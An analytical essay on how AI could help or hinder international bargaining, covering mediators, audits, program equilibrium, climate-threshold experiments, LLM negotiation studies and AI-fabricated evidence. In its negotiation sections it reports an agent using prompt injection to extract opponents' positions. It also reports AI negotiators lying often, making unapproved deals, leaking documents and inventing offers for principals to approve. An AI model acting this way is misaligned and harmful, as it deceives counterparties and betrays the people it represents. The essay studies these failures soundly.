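A shift in power can create a commitment problem. A state that expects to become much stronger may sincerely offer an equal split today, but its rival knows that the stronger state could demand more in ten years. The political scientist Tingley argues that in such cases war becomes more likely when the two states are more likely to keep dealing with each other, because the declining state has more future losses to fear. A lead in AI creates this problem if it shifts power quickly.

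AI looks most useful when a government has private information about facts, such as the cost of closing a coal plant. An audit could check that cost without publishing it. A government's willingness to walk away from negotiations is much harder to verify, because it isn't recorded in any database and may change during them. AI could help states commit by making one state's action depend on another's, but it can't keep future governments from wanting to abandon the arrangement.

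### A conditional pledge by three states

Governments made conditional climate offers long before they had AI. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent on similar terms. After the others rejected both offers, Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8 percent cut.

Molina and colleagues study a more flexible kind of pledge. Each of two countries first announces how much it will cut for every tonne the other cuts unconditionally. Both then choose their unconditional cuts. In equilibrium, both emit less and are better off than without an agreement. But if both can go back on their announcements, they return to their original emissions. Molina and colleagues leave the case of many countries open.

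A simpler pledge by three states shows what AI could add. Suppose each cut takes 5 from the state that makes it and gives 3 to every state, including that one.

| States that cut | Payoff to each state that cuts | Payoff to each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 4 | – |

No state will cut alone. Two states, A and B, will cut together, but the third, C, then prefers to stay out because its payoff is 6 instead of 4. If each of the three pledges to cut only if both of the others do, C can no longer get 6 by staying out. Its refusal would stop the other two from cutting and leave it with nothing, so it joins and gets 4.

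To reach that pledge, the states could use the tools in Forethought's 2026 follow-up paper, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each government would tell an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would then send confidential information to a neutral AI mediator, which would look for a deal that all three states would accept. Suppose the mediator divides the gains equally and C claims that its cut costs 8 instead of 5. The mediator calculates a total gain of 9 and gives each state 3, which requires A and B to pay C 1 each. Because C's cut really costs 5, C ends up with 6, while A and B get 3 each. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can always make honesty the best strategy, and aims instead for designs in which lying seldom helps.

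Confidential monitoring could catch this lie. In Forethought's sketch, the parties jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. It examines all of one party's data, requests anything that seems to be missing, and reports its answers and how good its access was. The operators then delete the data. In C's case, the auditor could check the cost of the cut and later confirm that C had made it. This is an attempt to build the monitor that Coe and Vaynman's theorem requires, one that reveals only whether a party has complied.

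The last step would be to make the pledge automatic. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium shows how this could work in principle. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the others before it acts. The three states could each submit a program that cuts if the other two programs are identical to it and does not cut otherwise. All three then cut and get 4 each. A state that submits anything else gets 0 at best, because the other two programs then do not cut. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single round, with no later punishment.

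An extra space in one program would stop all the cuts, though the states could avoid that by attaching an agreed text to the treaty. Choosing the text is harder, because matching programs could also hold A and B to their cuts while exempting C, which would give A and B 1 each and C 6. A and B would accept this if the alternative were no cuts at all. It is also an equilibrium for all three programs to refuse to cut. The states would therefore still have to bargain over which program to run, which is the problem Fearon says comes first.

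### Objections and replies

A government can replace its program or ignore its output. Software can release a payment, but a government has to close the coal plants and keep them closed after the next election. One response is a deposit that a state forfeits if it cheats. In the example, C gains 2 if the others cut and it doesn't, so a deposit of slightly more than 2 would remove the temptation. If the states made the cut in ten equal steps, and stopped when anyone missed one, a deposit of just over 0.2 would be enough. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a related scheme, in which refunds from a common fund give countries an incentive to join, stay and comply.

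Deposits work less well against a state that never signs. If C refuses, A and B can still gain 1 each by cutting without it, and C expects them to do so. Their pledge to cut only if C does is credible only if something stops them from going ahead without C, such as a deposit of more than 1 each that they would lose by doing so. That might persuade C to join, but if C still refused, say because its parliament voted the treaty down, nobody would cut. A and B might reasonably prefer to stay free to cut without C and accept a smaller treaty.

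Automated rulings face a similar difficulty. Forethought imagines AI arbitrators that settle disputes cheaply and release money held in escrow. Kyoto's penalty was also meant to be automatic. A country that exceeded its cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent. But Barrett's 2008 paper notes that the country could demand a looser cap for that period or fail to comply again. By contrast, the United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003, though a World Trade Organization ruling alone hadn't been enough. It acted after the European Union, backed by the ruling, threatened tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit. Faster arbitration would have shortened the dispute, but the threat still depended on an injured party that could retaliate without harming itself much.

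States may also distrust the mediator. Whoever builds or hosts it could bias it or copy the secrets it handles, and a party could feed it false data. Forethought accepts that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet. It recommends starting with lower-stakes uses, such as financial audits and supply chains, and eventually proving to both sides what code a machine is running. This order is sensible, but success in commercial audits would be weak evidence that the system would work for nuclear arsenals, because a hostile intelligence service would try much harder to deceive it.

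The same tools can also help parties collude. A few large emitters could use a confidential mediator to agree on terms that push costs onto countries outside the talks. Forethought also worries about companies conspiring against the public. It argues that the benefits are very large, that others will probably build these tools anyway with less care, and that some versions, such as openly conducted facilitation, are hard to misuse. It still considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In treaty talks, the parties could keep each state's data confidential but publish the terms, so that outsiders could at least see the costs they would bear.

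Coercion is harder to prevent, because a tool that can bind a state to cooperate can also bind it to refuse. Suppose C moves first and installs a program that will never cut. A and B can then do no better than to cut without C, and C gets 6. If all three install such a program, nobody cuts and each gets 0. A treaty could allow only programs that cut when others cut, but C would have to agree to that rule before it installed anything.

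## Experiments: shared forecasts, AI mediation, machine negotiation and translation

Barrett's theory predicts that states will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the threshold that triggers it, and usually fail if they don't. He and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this with students playing a game for real money.

### How precise a forecast has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, which stood for emission cuts. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Nobody told the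 players that the game was about climate.

When everyone knew the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten avoided it. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of losing.

The collapse follows from the payoffs. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone buys 15, each player ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none triggers the loss and ends up with €22.75. If the group might need up to 200 chips and everyone buys 20 to be safe, each player ends up with €30. But each of the ten then has an incentive to skip the ten expensive chips. A player who does so alone saves €10, gives up 50 cents in returns, and raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to only 10 percent,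 which costs €1.50 on average. That player can expect €38.

Players who faced an uncertain threshold still proposed higher totals and pledged slightly more than players who knew the threshold, but 82 percent of them then gave less than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged.

By the same arithmetic, a forecast would have to narrow the possible thresholds to a range of about 15.8 chips or less for buying another chip to pay. If the range spans w chips, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, so buying it pays when 0.05 + 15/w is at least 1. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, with ten groups for each.

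| Possible threshold | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. So to sustain cooperation in this game, a forecast had to be accurate to within about 5 percent on either side of the midpoint.

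Climate cooperation may require more or less precision than the game did. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, players could tolerate a range twice as wide. A country with a lot to lose should therefore act on a vaguer forecast than one with little to lose, but the players in these games were all identical. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million. If the game's proportions applied, a model that halved that range would still leave it about twice as wide as it needed to be.

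A better forecast can also show that a problem is worse than expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They then contributed much more than groups that got no warning. Over the whole game, though, their total was not significantly higher than that of groups that knew from the start only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200.

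Timing was part of the problem. Before the warning, groups had contributed about 60 tokens, in line with full cooperation on the old threshold. They could contribute at most 100 more in the last five rounds, which would have brought their total to only about 160. In an earlier experiment by the same team, where the warning left the expected threshold unchanged, a 90 percent cut in uncertainty more than doubled the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

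Hurlstone and colleagues also found less damage from uncertainty than Barrett and Dannenberg did. With the lower threshold, groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Playing over several rounds may have helped, since players could see whether others were contributing before they committed everything.

None of these experiments used an AI forecast. The players had no reason to doubt the ranges, because the experimenters set them, but a government can dispute a forecast, especially one from a rival's laboratory. If an AI model narrowed the range only for its owners, everyone else would still face the wider range.

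### An AI that drafts common ground

Negotiators who agree on the facts still need a text that everyone can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could write one. The system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

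About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The participants vote, criticise the winner in writing, and receive revised drafts made the same way.

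In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. In 75 of the groups, the researchers compared the machine with a human mediator, a participant they had picked at random, trained, and promised a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The comparison provides little evidence about professional mediators, who would also have talked to the parties.

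The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. This gap widened by about eight points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so consulting everyone privately may matter more than who does it. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds rather than the minutes people needed.

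The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Agreement increased again. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 percent, though the evidence for that shift was marginal. Views on Brexit did not change.

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a model that is now several generations old. The specially trained Chinchilla still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss how to make such mediators fair to very large groups, but note that few studies have measured how well language models support deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in AI-mediated discussions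 still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

Unlike these volunteers, diplomats act on instructions, so a diplomat who finds a compromise persuasive has to ask a ministry before accepting it, and the ministry may have to ask a parliament. Diplomats also have reason to misstate their positions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that adding up how strongly people feel would reward exaggeration, and that using rankings reduces the problem. But the machine predicts those rankings from what each party writes, so a government could still distort them by misstating its position.

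The voting rule would also need to change, because United Nations climate talks decide by consensus and a ranked-choice election can pick a text that one party in five rejects. An earlier version of the system tried a rule that counts only the view of the most dissatisfied participant, which is closer to consensus. Such a rule would probably produce vague promises, such as to "enhance ambition", that every country can endorse but whose fulfilment can't be verified.

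### Language models as bargainers

The Habermas Machine searches for wording that a group will endorse, while in other experiments language models bargain for one side. In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a tournament in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in more than 180,000 negotiations. They all ran on the same model, so differences in the results came largely from the instructions.

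The team's paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), found that agents with warm instructions reached more deals. These agents expressed gratitude and used positive language more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that they were also more likely to end in deadlock. The best overall agent wrote out its goals, limits and likely trade-offs before it made an offer, and hid those notes from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations. These findings are correlations, because people chose their own instructions, and someone who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

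The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opposing models reveal their bargaining positions. It then used this information to press for terms they would accept. Its opponents rated the experience in the bottom 4 percent of the tournament. States that have to negotiate again the next year would remember such treatment, though it hardly matters in a single sale.

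That tournament used a model from 2024. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on exercises from a business school's negotiation course. It measured each side's share of the surplus, the value a deal adds beyond what both sides would have without one. In a negotiation over a property's price, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus and trained students 40 percent. In a job negotiation with several issues to trade, the students took 54 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

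Two copies of GPT-5 negotiating with each other captured 96 percent of the possible surplus in a job negotiation, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students. This partly supports Forethought's argument that AI could find good deals that negotiators miss. But the exercises came with exact scores for every outcome, whereas a cabinet rarely knows how many tonnes of emissions it would trade for a patent waiver, and its members may disagree.

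The AI negotiators in the study also lied a good deal. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human annotators, put the lie rate at about 40 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Lying was associated with a slightly larger share of the surplus, with an estimated gain of about three percentage points for an agent that always lied over one that never did. Lie rates were often much higher when only the price was at stake, and one model's rose from 6 to 47 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check in such talks. If so, the confidential audits that Forethought proposes could make AI negotiators, as well as governments, more honest.

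An AI negotiator can also fail the government it represents. Some models in *PieArena* accepted deals worse than walking away, up to 5 percent of the time. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives agents a limit they must not cross and a range of offers they may accept only with their principal's approval. Depending on the model, agents made an unapproved deal or shared a protected document in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. Some asked their principal to approve an offer that the other side had never made. When an opponent hid an instruction in a message, models followed it between 5 and 57 percent of the time. The best model represented its principal faithfully in 75 percent of negotiations, while a simple program with fixed rules did so in 92 percent.

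Several of the models in that test were small, and the strongest current systems would probably do better. Even so, an unauthorised offer could do more harm in diplomacy than in a job negotiation. A government that withdraws an offer looks unreliable, and the other side may treat the withdrawn offer as the new starting point. A ministry could avoid most of this harm by having the model prepare offers and a diplomat make them.

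### Simulated climate talks

Unlike business exercises, the RICE-N simulation in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) models the climate, along with the world economy. A software agent runs each invented region. It negotiates with the other agents, then sets its region's savings, emission cuts, trade and tariffs. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions over many simulated decades and shifting towards those that earn higher rewards.

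Zhang and colleagues built RICE-N to let researchers compare rules for negotiation, and they invited others to compete. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations on the basis of regional trade organizations* (Dai, 2023), for example, proposed conducting the talks through existing trade groups. In the basic version of RICE-N, once an agent agrees to cut emissions by at least 20 percent, the software removes the option of a smaller cut. This makes bargaining easier to study but leaves out the problem of enforcement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements are less realistic than ones in which regions see who has cheated and learn to punish them.

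*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) replaced the hard limit with a penalty for countries that did less than they had promised. Four identical countries agreed each year from 2016 to 2085 how much effort to put into cutting methane, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of rewards over three runs for each penalty. Rewards are negative because they count the costs of climate damage and policy, so a figure closer to zero is better.

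| Penalty | Combined reward | Peak warming | Highest average commitment by any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | – |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, the countries could make promises but had little reason to keep them. A low penalty reduced the violations, and a medium one ended them. With a high penalty, countries promised much less, which Moll-Elsborg and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between enforcement and ambition. Barrett described the same tension in actual climate treaties. In the simulation, however, the high penalty did not make warming worse. The countries still cut emissions about as much as before, though in some runs at a higher total cost. Three runs are too few to say how reliably this happens.

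The larger limitation is that the simulation imposes the fine automatically. No country has to impose it, pay for it or risk retaliation, and none can leave the simulation to avoid it. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe the work as a way to test designs for agreements and do not use it to predict what countries will do. They also note that the simulated countries are identical, while differences in income, damage and bargaining power dominate real talks.

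### Translation, drafting and small delegations

Diplomats already use AI for more routine work. United Nations translators use eLUNa, software the organisation built for its own documents. It shows them earlier translations and machine suggestions, which they correct. Faster translation gives delegations more time to study a text, but it is weak evidence that they reach better agreements.

Small delegations could benefit most, because a team of three can't follow ten meetings at once and may get a long draft in English the night before a vote. A language model could translate the draft, list what has changed since the last version, and flag clauses that conflict with the government's instructions. It would not get the delegates into closed meetings or build the friendships through which they hear about them. Someone would also have to read the model's output and decide what to do about it,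 so attention would remain scarce.

*PieArena* gives some reason to expect weaker parties to catch up. The researchers gave the models software that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round. The strongest models gained little from it, but some weaker ones gained a lot. When Grok 3 negotiated with a copy of itself, the software raised the share of the possible surplus it captured from 85 percent to 96 percent. A small country may therefore not need the best model if it prepares well. But the students' results against GPT-5 suggest that a delegation without AI could do worse than one that has it, at least when the two bargain over a single number.

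Secrecy makes the choice of model harder. A delegation that sends its instructions to a foreign company's servers has to trust that nobody at the company or in its home government will read them. The delegation could instead run a small model on its own computers. But small models were among those that leaked secrets and followed hidden instructions in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, and a rival could hide such instructions in a draft treaty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that the stronger agent is better placed to find and exploit flaws in the weaker one. A rich state could test its messages on every model that a small delegation might plausibly use.

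Better negotiating also can't make up for a weak alternative to a deal. Curhan cautions that the advantage of warmth may shrink when power is very unequal, because a side with no good alternative may keep negotiating even when the other treats it badly. Suppose a deal between a large and a small state would be worth 100 in total, and that without it the large state would have 80 and the small one nothing. They are bargaining over the remaining 20. An AI adviser that raised the small state's share of that 20 from 40 to 60 percent would increase what it gets from 8 to 12, leaving the large state with 88.

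## Experiments and cases: fabricated evidence in disputes over compliance

A state that accuses another of breaking an agreement has to persuade governments that have their own reasons to believe or doubt the charge. AI makes it easier to fabricate evidence for a false accusation. It also makes it easier for a guilty state to dismiss real evidence as fabricated, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend".

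### From accusation to accepted evidence

An accusation becomes accepted evidence in roughly five steps, and a forger or a guilty state can interfere with any of them.

| Step | What happens | Where a fake can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite, inspector or witness records something | A forger supplies a synthetic image, recording or document |
| Custody | Officials store the file or sample and pass it on | Someone swaps the file or alters part of it |
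| Analysis | Experts work out what the evidence shows | Fake reference images mislead the experts or their software |
| Disclosure | The accuser publishes some of what it has | Forgeries circulate alongside the real evidence |
| Judgment | Other states decide whether to believe it | The accused state claims that real evidence is fake |

A state that takes pictures with its own satellites controls how the images are collected and stored, so a forger would have to break into its systems to deceive it. Other governments see only what that state publishes and can't easily check it, so even genuine proof may not convince them.

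Recordings and documents are even harder to check. A recorded order can show who was responsible for a crater or new building seen in a satellite image. But such recordings often come from an informant or an intercepted call, and the accuser will want to keep the details secret. Other states then lack provenance, a checkable record of where the evidence came from and any changes made to it.

### What the possibility of forgery does to real evidence

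Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another state has broken a treaty. It sees an incriminating image of a kind that turns up in 80 percent of violations and 1 percent of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases with the same 20 percent chance of a violation, the 200 violations produce 160 images and the 800 innocent cases produce 8. So 160 of the 168 images come from violations, and the government should be about 95 percent sure that the state broke the treaty.

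If forgers raise the share of innocent cases that produce an image from 1 percent to 20 percent, those cases will also produce 160 images. The government can then be only 50 percent sure that an image shows a real violation, even though the real images are as good as before.

Forgery also widens disagreements between governments. In the table, an ally of the accused state initially puts the probability of guilt at 5 percent, a neutral state at 20 percent and a rival at 60 percent.

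| Belief in a violation | Ally | Neutral state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the image | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| After it, if forgeries are rare | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| After it, if forgeries are common | 17% | 50% | 86% |

One good image brings all three close to agreement when forgeries are rare, but it pushes the ally and the rival further apart when forgeries are common, even though both reason correctly from it.

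Nobody has measured how often forgers fabricate evidence of treaty violations, so the 20 percent is only an illustration. Whether a denial works depends on how common people believe fabrication to be, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out in a similar calculation. That gives some people a reason to make fakes that they expect others to expose. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). An investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

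### How well people and software detect fakes

People are not very good at recognising AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified 54 percent of a deliberately difficult selection of pictures correctly, when guessing would have given 50. With a different set of images, participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) recognised 76 percent of the AI images and 74 percent of the real photographs. Their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 percent, so the average is a poor predictor of how they would do against a forger who picks the best of many attempts.

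Professionals do no better without training. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts in 2024. The analysts judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class on the usual flaws in AI pictures, and judged 40 more. Their accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points, from 72 percent. Most of the gain came from recognising real photographs as real, whereas training in earlier studies had often made people more suspicious of all images. But the test images all showed people, and the class taught flaws such as malformed hands and garbled lettering. Newer image generators make these flaws less often, and few of them would appear in a satellite picture of a missile base.

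Detection software works very well on the kinds of fakes it was trained on, but less well on new ones. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, trained five detectors on real and synthetic overhead images. The best two classified 99 percent of images correctly when the test images came from the same sources and AI generators as the training images. When both the sources and the generators were new, their accuracy fell to 81 and 82 percent, and another detector recognised only 54 percent of the real images as real. Such errors would help a state that had broken an agreement to dismiss real evidence as fake, especially if the evidence came from a new satellite whose images were not in the training data.

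The better of the top two detectors correctly identified 93 percent of real images and 72 percent of fakes under these harder conditions. Suppose the neutral government in the example, which was 50 percent sure of a violation, runs its image through that detector. If the detector labels the image real, the government can be 75 percent sure. If it labels the image fake, the figure drops to 9 percent, which is lower than before the image appeared. The detector would wrongly label about 7 percent of real images as fake.

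The example also assumes that the forger hasn't tried the detector first. Since 28 percent of fakes pass, a forger who could test images privately would need fewer than four attempts on average to find one that passes, if the detector's errors are independent. A passing result would then be almost no evidence that an image is real.

### Whether false denials work

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

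Among participants who had read about the incident, either reply raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Among participants who had watched a video, three of four tests found no significant benefit from replying. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

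Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect with video. They showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politician scored between 4.1 and 4.4 after claiming the clip was a deepfake and about 3.0 after apologising.

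This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the difference came from participants being more likely to think the video was fake. Their experiment had no group that read a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues included one for written reports, and found that calling a story misinformation did not work significantly better than simply denying it. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore come simply from denying the accusation.

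A person's reputation also affects whether others believe him when he falsely calls evidence fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined how people in Sudan responded when a public figure wrongly dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated. Fewer people believed him than believed an actual deepfake, and many cited his record as their reason for doubting him.

All these participants were members of the public, whereas governments have intelligence services and can ask for the original file. In *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, Morse and Pratt (2025) expect doctored videos and false reports to help leaders justify breaking international rules, and cite research in which invented pretexts reduced the backlash at home and abroad. They acknowledge that there is much less evidence on how false information affects foreign policy decisions than on how it affects public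 opinion.

### Fakes in the India-Pakistan and Iran conflicts

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, someone altered footage of a Pakistani military spokesman so that he appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets reported it as real. The Pakistani government knew what it had lost, so the fake could mislead only people outside it. India could withhold confirmation of its own losses without a fake, and did so until the end of May.

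Forgers also produced satellite images during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures that supposedly showed the destruction of an American radar in Qatar. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the parked vehicles. The "after" picture was AI-generated, and AAP FactCheck's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reported that it carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add.

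The pictures showed the American Fifth Fleet's base, not the one in Qatar. But Iranian missiles had hit both bases, and genuine satellite images showed damage at the Fifth Fleet's base. The newspaper had fabricated evidence for a claim that was partly true. According to the technology site The Decoder, limits on releasing commercial satellite images during the war also left gaps that fakes could fill.

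Fabricated evidence can weaken the accuser's own case, as it did in the dispute over a school in the Iranian city of Minab. American strikes hit the school on 28 February, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. But the Iranian embassy in Austria had posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack. Alimardani told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that such fakes, once exposed, helped people who denied that the bombing had happened.

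### Inspectors misled or governments excused

None of these cases shows a fake deceiving an inspector or changing a government's view of whether a rival had broken the rules. The record may be misleading, because an undetected forgery would be counted as genuine. But the known fakes mostly deceived the public, and fact-checkers generally exposed them.

Officials are easier to deceive when they have to act before anyone can check the evidence. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, an AI-generated picture appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. According to Kamali and colleagues, the rail operator stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The inspection settled whether the damage was real. A treaty body that can send inspectors has the same advantage, unless the accused state keeps them out or leaders feel they must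 respond within hours.

The dispute over chemical weapons in Syria shows that a government does not need AI to dismiss evidence as fabricated. In April 2017, before the word "deepfake" was in general use, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. President Bashar al-Assad called it a fabrication. Earlier that year, he had dismissed a report by Amnesty International by saying, "You can forge anything these days".

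Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could not safely visit the site, so they relied partly on samples that others had collected. Russia and Syria objected to this gap in the chain of custody. Yet samples that the Syrian government itself handed over also contained sarin, and the investigators found chemical markers that pointed to Syria's own stockpile. They held the Syrian government responsible in October 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate in the United Nations Security Council, and the investigation ended.

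AI would have given Syria and Russia a more plausible story, but Russia could use its veto even with a poor one. Doubt matters more where states decide by majority. In April 2021, after a further inquiry had blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks, OPCW members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. To defeat it by persuading supporters to abstain, a campaign of doubt would have had to sway 58 of the 87. Under a consensus rule, one government with an excuse could have blocked the motion.

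### Provenance, sensors, seals and laboratories

A camera can cryptographically sign a picture when taking it, and editing software can add a record of each change. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a technical standards group, publishes a common format for these records. Dashti (2026) explains in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* that a record of origin cannot prove that the camera was trustworthy or that the event happened as the picture suggests. A digital fingerprint taken when an investigator collects a file shows only that nobody has changed the file since then, so a file that was already fake would still pass the check.

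Signatures also make unsigned evidence less credible. In the example with common forgeries, suppose cameras sign 90 percent of genuine images and forgers can't sign any. A signed image makes the neutral government 95 percent sure of a violation, the same as when forgery is rare. An unsigned image leaves it about 10 percent sure, compared with 50 percent when no images are signed. Satellite companies could sign all their images, but people in war zones often can't sign theirs because they use cheap phones, send files through apps that strip out the records, or would be in danger if a picture identified them. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps that let witnesses control what identifying data they attach.

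Independent sensors avoid some of this unfairness because they can support an unsigned picture. In the example, a second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the neutral government's belief from 50 to 80 percent, and a third would raise it to 94 percent. This works only if a forger who faked one piece could not easily fake the others. A satellite picture and a soil sample meet that condition, while two satellite pictures from the same company's server barely do.

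When a state agrees to inspection, inspectors can use instruments that protect evidence from the moment of collection. At nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that authenticate their own recordings and sit in tamper-indicating cases. Altering a recording leaves a trace, but the host state still controls what happens in front of the camera and elsewhere on the site.

The OPCW has physical samples analysed by laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests. It splits each sample, seals the parts and sends them with control samples to at least two laboratories, so that a single dishonest or careless laboratory can't decide the result. AI-generated images don't threaten this procedure. It is weakest before the samples are sealed, as the Khan Shaykhun case showed.

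Governments can still claim that evidence might be fake, but courts have asked for reasons. When Russia challenged a photograph before the European Court of Human Rights, the court said in 2022 that pointing to "potential" fakery fell well short of showing fabrication. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen interviewed 12 judges of the International Criminal Court, who did not regard deepfakes as a major threat to the use of videos and photographs from ordinary people. One judge said the court would want a reasonable basis for any claim of tampering.

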